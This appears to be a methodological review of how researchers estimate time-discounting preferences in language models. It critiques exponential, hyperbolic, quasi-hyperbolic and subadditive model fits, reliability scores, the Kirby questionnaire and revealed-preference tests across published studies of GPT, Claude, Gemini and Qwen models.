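A falling later share is therefore compatible with exponential discounting, and hyperbolic discounting predicts a rising one if there is little noise. The share pooled over all the offered rates depends on both the break-even rate and the noise. The noise does not shift the break-even rate itself. For the noisy exponential chooser, the later share crosses one half at an offered rate of 100% at every delay, and only the steepness of the crossing changes with the delay.

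GPT-3.5 has no break-even rates to compare. It chooses the later reward less often at one year, and this drop fits neither the noisy exponential chooser nor the hyperbolic one.

The sooner reward was always one month away, so delays below one year put the later reward 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7 months from now, and longer delays put it 13, 19, 25 or 37 months away. The drop comes exactly where the number of months goes from one digit to two. GPT-3.5 may therefore have reacted to the large-looking number rather than the long wait, and the grid has no delays between six and twelve months to separate the two explanations. Asking about rewards in 9, 10 and 11 months, or writing "one year and one month" instead of "13 months", would help distinguish them.

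### Insensitivity to delay can look like hyperbolic discounting

Suppose that a language model waits only if the later reward is at least double the sooner one, whatever the delay. Its break-even annual interest rate i for a delay of T years satisfies (1 + i)^T = 2, so the rate is 409,500% at one month, 100% at one year and 26% at three years. A researcher who plotted these rates would see extreme impatience in the short run and growing patience in the long run, even though the delay does not affect the model's choices.

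When the sooner reward is immediate, this rule gives the same answers as a quasi-hyperbolic chooser with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of zero, however long the delay to the later reward. Postponing both payments separates the two. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser then breaks even at 0%, because it values a payment equally at all future dates, while the language model that ignores dates still requires double.

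Milder inattention has a similar effect. Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, argue that people's choices respond too little to time, and propose the discount function

D(t) = exp(−(at)^b).

Here a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to time. When b is 1, the function is exponential. As b falls towards zero, the length of the wait matters less, until the chooser distinguishes only between present and future. If a is 0.09 per year and b is 1, the break-even rate is 9.4% at every delay. If b is 0.5 instead and the sooner reward is immediate, the rate is 183% at one month, 35% at one year and 19% at three years.

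To estimate b, the researcher divides the sooner amount by the later amount that the chooser finds equally good at each delay. This ratio is D(t) if value is linear. Plotting ln(−ln D(t)) against ln t should then give a straight line with slope b. The slope would be zero for the language model that always requires double the sooner amount, whatever the delay.

People's sensitivity to delay depends on how the questions are presented. Ebert and Prelec asked 309 people how much an $80 prize, delayed by between one day and one year, was worth to them today. Some people valued the prize at all five delays and others at only one. Those who saw all five were more sensitive to the delay, discounting the near future less and the distant future more. Experiments on language models usually start a new conversation for every question, so each prompt contains only one delay, like the questions given to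 the less sensitive group. Language models may not react as people did, but a researcher could test this by putting several delays in one prompt.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) offer evidence in *Complexity and Time* that the difficulty of the calculation causes much of this insensitivity in people. They paired ordinary questions about delayed money with questions that involved no delay. For example, they paired valuing $50 in twelve months with valuing an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" by 4% twelve times, which is about $31. In the questions without a delay, any answer other than the exponential one was a mistake that cost the participant money.

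People still undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers and got a beta of 0.85, which researchers would normally interpret as strong present bias. They conclude that estimates of beta based only on the shape of discounting across delays overstate present bias, but comparisons between front-end delays do not. This makes sense because a chooser that responds too weakly to the length of the delay makes the same error in both questions if the delay between the rewards stays the same.

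A researcher could give the shrinking questions to a language model as well. If the model answers them correctly but its break-even rates still fall as the delay grows, poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause. But when a question states no discount rate, the model could still be using a rule such as doubling.

### Subadditivity and the split-interval test

*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) offers a rival explanation called subadditive discounting, in which people discount more over a period when it is divided into parts. This also makes the yearly rate higher for short delays than for long ones, even if the chooser is no more impatient about the near future than about the distant future.

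The doubling rule is an extreme example. A chooser that follows it requires double the money to wait from today until next year, and double again to wait from next year until the year after, which makes four times the original amount. If the two years are offered as a single wait, it requires only double.

No discount function permits this. Scholten and Read (2006), in *Discounting by Intervals*, show why. The discounting between two dates is a ratio of weights, so for three dates s, m and l in order,

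D(m)/D(s) × D(l)/D(m) = D(l)/D(s).

The weight for the middle date cancels, so the two steps must give the same result as the single one. This holds for exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and for any other model that weights a reward only by its delay from today.

The split-interval test checks this equality. The researcher finds the break-even rate for each half of a period and for the whole period, converts each rate into the multiple of the sooner amount that the chooser requires, and compares the product of the two halves' multiples with the multiple for the whole period. The subadditive chooser in the table uses Ebert and Prelec's formula with a = 0.09 and b = 0.5, but measures time between the payments instead of from today.

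| Chooser | Today to year 1 | Year 1 to year 2 | Two steps multiplied | Today to year 2 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, delta 10% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, beta 0.9, delta 10% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Subadditive | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| Always requires double | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The first two columns test stationarity, and the last two test subadditivity. A subadditive chooser can pass the first test and fail the second, while a hyperbolic chooser does the reverse. If every sooner reward were immediate, the subadditive chooser would have break-even rates of 183%, 35% and 19% at one month, one year and three years, the same as Ebert and Prelec's chooser above.

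The test can't be run on Goli and Singh's grid or Fish and colleagues' grid, because the sooner date never changes in either. It can be run on the 120-question grid described earlier, which includes twelve-month delays starting today and in a year, and a 24-month delay starting today. The sooner amount is the same in all three, so the comparison assumes that the required multiple does not depend on the size of the reward. To avoid that assumption, the researcher can find the later amount that makes the chooser indifferent over the twelve months starting today, then use it as the sooner amount for the twelve months starting in a year.

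Among people, the evidence for subadditivity is stronger than the evidence for a general decline in impatience. Read found strong subadditivity in three choice experiments and no sign that impatience declined. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, again found subadditivity when people stated matching amounts instead of choosing, and also found weak evidence of increasing patience. According to Scholten and Read, the effect of interval length had appeared in every relevant study, but the effect of postponing both payments had appeared in only some. They argue that the postponement effect, where it appeared, reflected the special appeal of an immediate reward, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

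Subadditivity can make choices circular. In an experiment by Roelofsma and Read that Scholten and Read describe, the options were 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. The most common circular pattern was to choose the sooner option in each neighbouring pair but prefer 10 guilders in seven weeks to 7 guilders in one week. No assignment of values to the four options fits those choices, so no discounted utility model can explain them, whatever its discount and utility functions. Six questions, one for each pair of options, are enough to look for the same cycle in a language model, with each question repeated in both option orders to check that the cycle is not noise.

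The direction of the effect can depend on the length of the intervals. In Scholten and Read's experiments, people discounted less when the researchers divided a period into very short parts, the opposite of subadditivity. A split-interval test over weeks may therefore give a different result from one over years, so a researcher who wants to rule out interval effects should run it at both scales.

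## Estimating a discount rate and comparing the fitted models

When a language model chooses the later reward more often as the offered interest rate rises, its answers give information about a discount rate. Researchers have estimated that rate by maximum likelihood, by fitting a step function to the share of later choices, and by drawing a curve through the amounts at which the language model is indifferent between the two rewards. All three methods give believable rates, but most of the studies assumed one form of discounting without testing it against another.

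### Maximum likelihood with a noise parameter

Goli and Singh used maximum likelihood on GPT-4, in the version dated 13 June 2023. They assumed linear value, exponential discounting and the choice rule with a noise parameter described earlier. Given a delta and a mu, that rule assigns each question a probability P that the answer is the later option. The log-likelihood of all the answers is

ln L(delta, mu) = Σ [y × ln P + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)],

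with one term per answer, where y is 1 for the later option and 0 for the sooner one. The estimates are the delta and mu that make this sum as large as possible.

Suppose a language model answers two questions ten times each, both with a delay of one year. It chooses the later option twice when the offered rate is 50% and six times when it is 200%. A delta of 156% and a mu of 0.39 reproduce both shares exactly, with a log-likelihood of −11.7. Lowering delta to 50% with the same mu changes the predicted shares to 50% and 86%. The log-likelihood falls to −15.6, which makes the observed answers about 50 times less probable. Real data have far more questions than parameters, so no pair of values reproduces every share, and the values that maximize the likelihood only approximate them.

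GPT-4 passed the test that GPT-3.5 failed. It chose the later reward more often as the offered rate rose, and the increase was steeper when it reasoned before answering. Goli and Singh collected 13,860 answers with each version of the prompt, then pooled them by whether the language, one of 22, lets speakers describe future events without marking them grammatically as future. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for delta.

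| Prompt | Future can go unmarked | Future generally marked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 171.5% to 194.8% | 194.8% to 221.0% |
| Reasoning first | 120.6% to 136.7% | 130.1% to 147.0% |

Reasoning before answering lowered the estimated discount rate by more than 50 percentage points in both groups and raised the overall share of choices for the later reward from 16% to 34.5%. Even so, the rates stayed far above those of people. With dollars in English and the answer-only prompt, the estimate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier human studies that used dollars. With kroner in Danish, it was 129%, compared with 25% to 28%.

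The effect of language is smaller and less certain. At the midpoints of the answer-only intervals, 1,000 tokens due in a year are worth 353 tokens today in the first group and 325 in the second. If the estimates are independent, that gap is about 2.8 standard errors. With reasoning first, it shrinks to 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. One group also has only ten languages and the other twelve, and GPT-4's share of later choices ranged from 4.9% in Russian to 29% in Malay, so a few unusual languages could produce a difference between the groups.

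To look for a reason for the difference in patience between languages, Goli and Singh sorted GPT-4's explanations by topic with a statistical model of word use. In languages that generally mark the future, GPT-4 wrote about 21% less on risk and uncertainty and 14% more on opportunity cost. They suggest that attitudes to risk may account for the difference in patience. The risk result fits that idea poorly, because doubt about a future payment should make a chooser less willing to wait, yet GPT-4 discussed risk less in the languages where it was less patient.

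All the answer-only estimates lie near the top of the tested range. Goli and Singh offered rates of 100% and 200%, but none in between or higher. For the second group the midpoint is 208%, so the fitted share of later choices stays below one half for every question in the grid. These answers set a lower bound on the break-even rate, and the upper end of the interval comes from extending the fitted curve past the highest rate offered. The interval is narrow because the model fits a single delta and a single mu to all nine delays.

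The larger weakness is that Goli and Singh fitted only the exponential form. If GPT-4's break-even rate fell as the delay grew, the estimated delta would be a compromise between nine different rates, and neither it nor its confidence interval would show the fall. They could have tested for this with the same answers by replacing 1/(1 + delta)^t with 1/(1 + kt) in the likelihood. Both forms have the same number of parameters, so their maximised log-likelihoods would be directly comparable. The quasi-hyperbolic form would have added nothing, because the sooner reward was never immediate.

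### The best-fitting step function

Fish and colleagues estimate a rate without a model of noise. For each delay they plot the later share against the later amount and join the points with straight lines. They compare this curve with that of a noiseless chooser with discount rate r, whose later share jumps from zero to one at

X = 100 × e^(rT),

where T is the delay in years. The area between the two curves, divided by the width of the range of amounts, measures how badly r fits. The litmus score is the rate with the smallest area, and the reliability score is one minus that area. For a single rate covering all four delays, they choose the one with the highest average reliability, searching from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 points. (The search for single delays must have gone further, because one of the resulting rates is 24.8%.)

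If the share of choices for the later reward never falls as the later amount rises, the best step is where that share crosses one half. The litmus score is then the break-even rate with continuous compounding, which is close to the yearly compound rate when rates are low. A score of 5% equals a yearly compound rate of 5.1%, and a score of 24.8% equals 28.1%.

| Language model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Reliability, all delays |
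|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
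| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.94 |
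| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.88 |

These rates are a small fraction of GPT-4's in 2023, though the prompts differ too much for a direct comparison. Models released later tended to be more reliable.

In 14 of the 16 language models, the rate is higher at one month than at one year, as both hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting predict. Fish and colleagues suggest that the language models may instead be allowing for a fixed cost of switching to the later payment, which matters most when the wait is short. But in 12 of the 16, the rate rises between one year and five years, which none of the three discount functions predicts. A language model might compare a one-year wait with a savings account and a five-year wait with the stock market, but nobody has tested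 that explanation.

A model can have a high reliability score at every delay even if no single rate fits them all, because the step can fall in a different place at each delay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores between 0.89 and 0.93 at the separate delays, with an average of 0.905, but its rate ranges from 24.8% down to 9.0%. Fitting a single rate to all four delays lowers its score to 0.84. GPT-5's score barely drops, from an average of 0.983 to 0.98, and its four rates are within 0.7 percentage points of one another. Of the 16 models, GPT-5 comes closest to exponential discounting.

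The reliability scores also depend on the width of the range. If the share of later choices rises in a straight line from zero to one over a band of $8, the area between that line and the best-fitting step is $2. Dividing this area by the width of the range and subtracting the result from one gives a reliability of 0.89 for the $19 range used at one year and 0.99 for the $139 range used at five years.

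A high reliability score does not show that choices respond to the interest rate. Suppose a chooser picks the later option in 22% of its answers, whatever the amount. At one year the amounts run from $101 to $120, and any discount rate of 18.3% or more puts the noiseless curve's step above $120. That curve is then zero over the whole range, so the area between it and the chooser's curve is 0.22 and the reliability is 0.78. If the candidate rates go up to 20%, those from 18.3% upwards fit equally well, and Fish and colleagues' rule of taking the median would give a litmus score of about 19%. The same chooser would also have a reliability of 0.78 at five years, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.76) and Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.68).

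Over all four delays, the flat chooser would score only 0.64, below every language model in the table. Its score falls because the 20% ceiling places the step inside the one-month and six-month ranges, where the noiseless chooser takes the later option and the flat chooser mostly does not. A chooser that always takes the sooner option would score a perfect 1 at one year, although its answers only put a lower bound on its discount rate. The reliability score is therefore a useful measure of noise after a language model has passed the interest-rate test, and the researcher should report the shares of later choices beside it.

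### Fitting a curve to indifference points

In the third procedure, the researcher finds the amount at each delay that makes the language model indifferent between the sooner and later rewards, then fits a discount function to those amounts.

In *LLM economicus?*, an early example, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) assumed the hyperbolic form from the start. They offered nine language models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, and collected 100 answers for each of 217 combinations. They took the immediate sum at which the answers split evenly as the present value of the delayed $1,000, then used regression to find the k for which 1/(1 + kt) came closest to those values.

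Ross and colleagues analysed only language models that passed a competence test. The present value had to fall as the delay grew, and the model had to prefer some money to none. Six of the nine models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two sizes of Llama 2 preferred $0 now to a positive sum in the future, while the smallest Llama 2 and Mistral 7B gave present values that did not fall steadily with the delay. All three models that passed discounted more steeply than the people in the older study on which the design was based. The hyperbolic curve explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's present values, 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's and 57% in Gemini 1.0 Pro's.

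The last figure indicates that Gemini's k describes its choices poorly, but the first two support hyperbolic discounting less strongly than they seem to. Suppose an exponential chooser with a discount rate of 10% values rewards at delays of one month, six months, and 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 years. A hyperbolic curve with a k of about 0.16 also explains 97% of the variation in those present values. Any function that starts near one and falls towards zero will follow another such function fairly closely, so a good fit favours one form only if a rival fits worse. The same limitation applies to estimates from the Kirby questionnaire, such as the k of 0.0016 that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found for both Claude and Gemini.

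*Utility Engineering* compared exponential and hyperbolic discounting. For each delay between one and 60 months, it fitted a logistic curve to a language model's choices between $1,000 now and various multiples of that sum later, then used the curve to find the multiple at which the model was indifferent. One divided by that multiple gives the discount weight at that delay. The study then fitted both discount functions to these weights and compared their mean absolute errors. The hyperbolic function fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, but the exponential function did not. Across language models, higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were associated with smaller hyperbolic errors and larger exponential errors.

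This is the most direct evidence that more capable language models discount hyperbolically, but it has several gaps. *Utility Engineering* excluded language models without consistent discount curves from its main analysis. That was reasonable, because a curve fitted to inconsistent answers means little, but it means the trend covers only models with consistent curves. If less capable models were excluded more often, the ones that remain are not typical of less capable models in general.

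The study also did not fit the quasi-hyperbolic form, so its result shows only that the hyperbolic form fit better than the exponential. Because the sooner payment was always immediate, a markdown on all delayed payments, or a fixed inconvenience of waiting, would also have pulled the weights away from the exponential curve.

A coarse set of amounts can produce the same pattern. Suppose the only multiples near 1 are 1 and 1.5. An exponential chooser with a discount rate of 10% refuses $1,000 and accepts $1,500 at every delay up to four years. The logistic curve would place the indifference point at roughly the same amount at every delay, perhaps $1,250. The discount weights would drop immediately to 0.8 and stay there, which looks much more hyperbolic than exponential. The result for short delays in *Utility Engineering* therefore depends on how many of its multiples were just above 1.

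*Utility Engineering* concludes that larger language models place considerable weight on future value, because hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to distant outcomes. It does give them more weight than exponential discounting if both discount equally over the near term, but in general the weight also depends on the discount rate. For example, a hyperbolic chooser with a k of 1 per year gives a payment in five years a weight of 0.17, while an exponential chooser with a discount rate of 10% per year gives it 0.62.

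### Comparing the forms fairly

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which allows a rough check on the hyperbolic result. In the table below, each form is fitted to GPT-4o's rates at one month and one year, then used to predict the rates at the other two delays. All rates are continuously compounded.

| | 1 month (fitted) | 1 year (fitted) | 6 months (predicted) | 5 years (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
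| GPT-4o's answers | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Exponential, 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.094 | 9.4% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, beta 0.994, 5.1% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The quasi-hyperbolic form predicts both remaining rates best. Its extra parameter guarantees a perfect fit in the first two columns, so only the last two test it. The hyperbolic form fails because its rate falls slowly when k is small. A hyperbolic chooser with a rate of 12.7% at one month would still have a rate of 12.0% at one year, more than double GPT-4o's.

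The three forms rank in the same order when fitted to Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices. None of them fits a language model such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose discount rate is highest at five years. GPT-4o's beta of 0.994 lowers the value of a delayed $100 payment by 63 cents, so a small fixed cost of waiting would explain its answers equally well. Questions with a front-end delay would be needed to tell whether this markdown applies only when the sooner payment is made today or to any wait.

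The check's result differs from that of *Utility Engineering* partly because the prompts and amounts differ, and perhaps also because the errors are on different scales. At one month, raising the yearly rate from 5.7% to 12.7% lowers the discount weight by only 0.006. At five years, raising it from 6% to 7% lowers the weight by 0.036. The mean absolute error in the weights therefore depends mostly on long delays and can miss a doubling of the rate at short ones, while an error in yearly rates has the opposite bias. The log-likelihood avoids this arbitrary choice of scale because it measures how well a model predicts the answers themselves, so each delay's influence depends on how much information its answers give about discounting.

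Counting parameters, a common way to make model comparisons fair, can mislead. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares a hyperbolic function with Ebert and Prelec's "constant sensitivity" function, each with two parameters and each including exponential discounting as a special case. When both must give a reward at time 10 a weight of 0.10, the hyperbolic function can produce only curves on which impatience declines, while constant sensitivity can also produce increasing impatience. A penalty based on the number of parameters would treat the two equally, although constant sensitivity can fit many more patterns, including random ones.

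Predicting held-out delays handles this better. On the 120-question grid described earlier, the researcher can fit all three forms to the answers at one, 12 and 24 months, then calculate each form's log-likelihood for the 600 answers at six months. Repeating this for each delay and adding the results gives each form a total score. If a form's flexibility only helped it fit noise, its score will be lower, because the noise at the held-out delay is different. Leaving out random answers instead would make the test too easy, because the remaining answers at the same delay already show where the language model switches.

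The best-fitting of the three discount functions can still describe the choices poorly, so it helps to include a fourth model as a baseline, one that ignores the amounts and dates and predicts the same share of later choices for every question. If none of the discount functions predicts choices at the held-out delays better than this baseline, the researcher has no grounds for reporting a discount rate from any of them.

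Researchers should report how many language models they excluded, at which step, and what those models' answers looked like. Tak and colleagues included the fitted surfaces for their reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, even though the trends were often weak or non-monotone. Omitting those two would have made the trends in open models look much clearer.

### Curved utility

Every estimate above treats value as linear in money. *It will be worth it, in the end* describes discounted utility as a financial calculation that replaces money with utility and the interest rate with a personal discount rate. Studies of language models so far have mostly replaced only the interest rate.

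Suppose a chooser's true discount rate is 10% and its utility is the square root of money. It is indifferent when

√r1 = √r2 / 1.1^T,

and squaring both sides gives r2 = r1 × 1.21^T. The break-even rate is 21% at every delay. A researcher who assumes linear value will report a discount rate of 21%, more than twice the true one. If utility is the amount raised to a power a, the relation is 1 + i = (1 + delta)^(1/a). Applied to the lower of GPT-4's two answer-only midpoints, 183%, square-root utility would reduce the discount rate to 68%.

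Utility curvature also affects which discounting formula fits better. An exponential chooser with square-root utility still looks exponential, but less patient. A hyperbolic chooser with the same utility needs a later reward of (1 + kT)² times the sooner amount to wait, which fits neither formula. Its discount curve lies between the two, so a fit that assumes linear utility could favour either, depending on the delays.

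*Utility Engineering* gives some reason to expect curvature in language models, since it found that a logarithmic curve often fitted very well to utility plotted against quantities of goods such as human lives, though it did not do this for money. The effect of curvature on estimated discount rates probably depends on the stakes. If a payment is added to existing wealth, value is close to linear over small differences such as those in Fish and colleagues' questions, where the two payments differ by at most $20 for delays of up to a year and at most $150 for a five-year delay. It may not be close to linear over Goli and Singh's range, where the later reward is up to 27 times the sooner one.

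Choices between two dated payments cannot separate curvature from discounting, as the first section explained, but dividing a budget can. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 split 100 points between a reward x1 today and a reward x2 in one month, at prices p1 and p2. They modelled its choices with the utility function

α × u(x1) + (1 − α) × u(x2), with u(x) = x^ρ / ρ,

where alpha is the weight on today and rho sets the curvature. If the chooser buys some of each reward, the best split satisfies

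ln(x2/x1) = [ln(p1/p2) + ln((1 − α)/α)] / (1 − ρ).

The slope of the response to prices determines rho, and given rho, the split at equal prices determines alpha. As rho approaches 1, value becomes linear, the slope grows without limit, and the chooser spends everything on the cheaper reward.

Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 was more patient than people in this task, whereas in Goli and Singh's experiment it refused to wait in 78% of its answers. However, small changes in alpha imply large changes in the annual discount rate, because the two dates are only a month apart. An alpha of 0.502 already implies a rate of 10% a year. Alpha also reflects any extra weight on immediate payment, so it cannot separate beta from delta.

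### Tests that assume no functional form

Chen and colleagues' main test uses the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which requires no formula for utility or discounting. If a chooser buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second, and strictly more if the second was cheaper. Choices violate the axiom if these rankings form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

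Suppose a dollar today costs one point and a dollar next month costs two. The chooser spends its 100 points on $20 today and $40 next month. When the prices are swapped, it buys $40 today and $20 next month. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for only 80 points. Its choices therefore reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which no utility function that rises with both rewards can explain.

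Afriat's theorem states that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises them. Chen and colleagues measure how far choices fall short with the critical cost efficiency index, the largest fraction of the original budgets at which some such function rationalises the choices. The index is 1 for choices that satisfy the axiom and 0.8 for the chooser in the example, whose budgets must all shrink by a fifth to remove every violation.

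GPT-3.5 scored high on this index, and its choices also followed the law of demand more closely than people's did: it bought less of a reward as the reward's price rose. The demand result is more relevant to discounting than the index because it suggests that GPT-3.5 responded to the return on waiting when it could divide a budget freely.

Neither result establishes that GPT-3.5 discounted the future. Chen and colleagues applied the same axiom to budgets for meat and tomatoes, where a high score is unrelated to time. The theorem treats today's reward and next month's simply as two goods, so a chooser that valued a dollar next month more than a dollar today could score 1. A chooser whose liking for next month's reward depended on how much it received today could also score 1. Discounted utility rules out that dependence because it values each date's reward separately and adds the values. The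 test also used only one pair of dates, so the delay never varied.

Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito have derived stricter tests of whether choices could come from exponential or quasi-hyperbolic discounting combined with some concave utility function, meaning one in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the dollar before it. The researcher doesn't have to specify the function.

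Suppose a dollar at the earlier date costs one point and a dollar at the later date costs 0.9. A chooser buys $60 and $44 when the dates are today and one month from now, but $30 and $78 when they are six and seven months from now. These choices contradict exponential discounting for every utility function in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. At the best split, the value before discounting of one more dollar at the earlier date, divided by that of one more at the later date, depends only on the prices and on how much weight is lost between the dates. Exponential discounting makes that loss the same in both cases, so the ratio should be the same too. But the ratio must be lower in the first case, because the chooser already has more at the earlier date and less at the later one.

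Quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows these choices because only the first case involves an immediate payment. The choices also satisfy the generalised axiom, because the two budgets offer rewards at different dates and neither chosen bundle was available in the other budget. Chen and colleagues' budgets always offer a choice between rewards today and one month later, so a researcher would have to add a second pair of dates to make this comparison with a language model.

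## Checking whether the result survives a different question format

A good fit shows that a discount function can summarise a language model's answers to one set of questions. If the fitted rate describes the language model and not just those answers, a researcher should find the same rate when asking about the same trade-off in another way. All three discount functions value an option only by its amount and date, so new labels, a reworded delay or a different form of answer should not change the rate. GPT-4 failed one such check, because its estimated rate fell when it reasoned before answering.

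Psychologists call agreement between two versions of a test parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews evidence that language models often lack it. Their personality profiles, for example, depend on whether letters or numbers mark the answer options.

Break-even rates are especially sensitive to format. In choices between investments, Buchanan and Foster found that irrelevant changes to the menu altered how strongly language models preferred one asset to another, but affected which one they chose only when they were close to indifferent, as a chooser is near its break-even rate. Suppose that a new wording adds b to the log-odds of the later option at every offered rate. In the noisy exponential model, the break-even rate i for a delay of T years then satisfies

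ln(1 + i) = ln(1 + delta) − b × mu / T.

If delta is 10%, mu is 0.01 and b is −1, the break-even rate is 11% at a delay of one year but 24% at one month. Researchers should therefore compare formats at the same delay and expect the largest disagreements at short delays.

### How the Kirby questionnaire produces a rate

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the same questions in two ways. They began with the 27-item Kirby questionnaire, in which every question has its own k, the value at which a hyperbolic chooser would find the two amounts equally good:

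k = (later amount / sooner amount − 1) / delay in days.

A chooser with a k of 0.00016 per day would value $54 today and $55 in 117 days equally. For $31 today and $85 in a week, this break-even k is 0.25. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, a psychology study that used the questionnaire, describes nine groups of three questions, with the same break-even k within each group. A chooser with a k of 0.0016 should take the sooner reward in the nine questions with lower break-even values and wait in the other 18. The scorer tries a k between each pair of neighbouring groups and keeps the one that matches the most answers. The consistency score is the share of answers that this k matches.

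With the default prompt, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, and Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude each had a k of 0.0016. Their consistency scores were 89% to 93%. The human control group in the original research had a k of 0.013 and a consistency of 96%, so the models looked five to eight times as patient as that group and almost as consistent. All four models pass the food study's cutoff, which excludes anyone below 80% consistency. Random answers would average about 62%, because the scoring method fits k to the answers.

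### What a high consistency score can hide

Because the questionnaire pairs generous offers with short waits, a simple rule can look like discounting. A chooser that ignores the delay and waits whenever the later amount is at least 15% larger would take the later option in exactly the 18 questions with a k of 0.0025 or more, and would score a k of 0.0016 with 100% consistency. A chooser that ignores the amounts and waits for anything due within 100 days would give the same 27 answers. The k reported for Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B is therefore no evidence that they weighed amounts against delays.

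Each question also tests only one later amount. If a language model chooses $85 in a week over $31 today, the smallest later amount it would accept could be $32 or $84. If it chooses the $31, that amount could be $86, or no amount might be enough. A set of answers can therefore fit a single discount rate k almost perfectly even if the smallest amounts the model would accept vary widely.

### Searching for the switching points

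In their second procedure, the decision-boundary method, Rios-Sialer and colleagues held each question's sooner amount and delay fixed and varied the later amount, up to 20 times the sooner amount. They used a binary search, which halves the remaining range at every step, to look for the later amount at which the answer changed from "now" to "later". They then calculated k from that amount. They ran the search at a temperature of zero and only on the two Qwen models, so it provides no evidence about Claude or Gemini.

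The "default" prompt itself described a persona, a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. A second prompt described a 36-year-old in treatment for heroin use. The table gives the results when the language models answered without reasoning first.

| Language model and persona | k from questionnaire | Switching points found | Median k at those points | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
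| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 1.249 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 0.252 |

A hyperbolic chooser with linear value would have the same k at every switching point. With the default persona, Qwen3-4B's median k was seven times its questionnaire estimate, and its highest k was about 260 times that estimate. A chooser deciding between $31 now and a larger amount in a week would switch at $35 if k were 0.018 and at $174 if k were 0.657.

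Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead emphasise that the switching points often differed by a factor of 100 to 400 from the "theoretical indifference points", meaning the k built into each question. That factor exaggerates the instability. A perfectly consistent chooser's k of 0.0016 would differ from the value built into the $31 question by a factor of about 156, because the offer in that question is very generous. The spread of k across questions is better evidence of instability, and it is still large.

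Some of the spread could come from a stable rule that isn't hyperbolic. The chooser that always wants 15% more would have a k of 0.021 on the one-week questions and 0.0008 on the 186-day question, a 27-fold range that the questionnaire would have missed completely. That range is still much narrower than the one for Qwen3-4B, whose highest k was 36 times its median.

The 19 questions with no switching point are harder to interpret. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat them as extreme impatience, because the language model never changed its answer even at 20 times the sooner amount. But Qwen3-8B's questionnaire score implies that it accepted at least 16 of the 27 printed offers, so it must have accepted at least eight of the offers in these 19 questions. For each of those, it either accepted every amount in the search, which would be extreme patience, or accepted the printed amount and refused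 a larger one, which would violate monotonicity. A binary search cannot reliably identify the second case because it assumes only one switch. Asking about several amounts on each side of the result would test that assumption.

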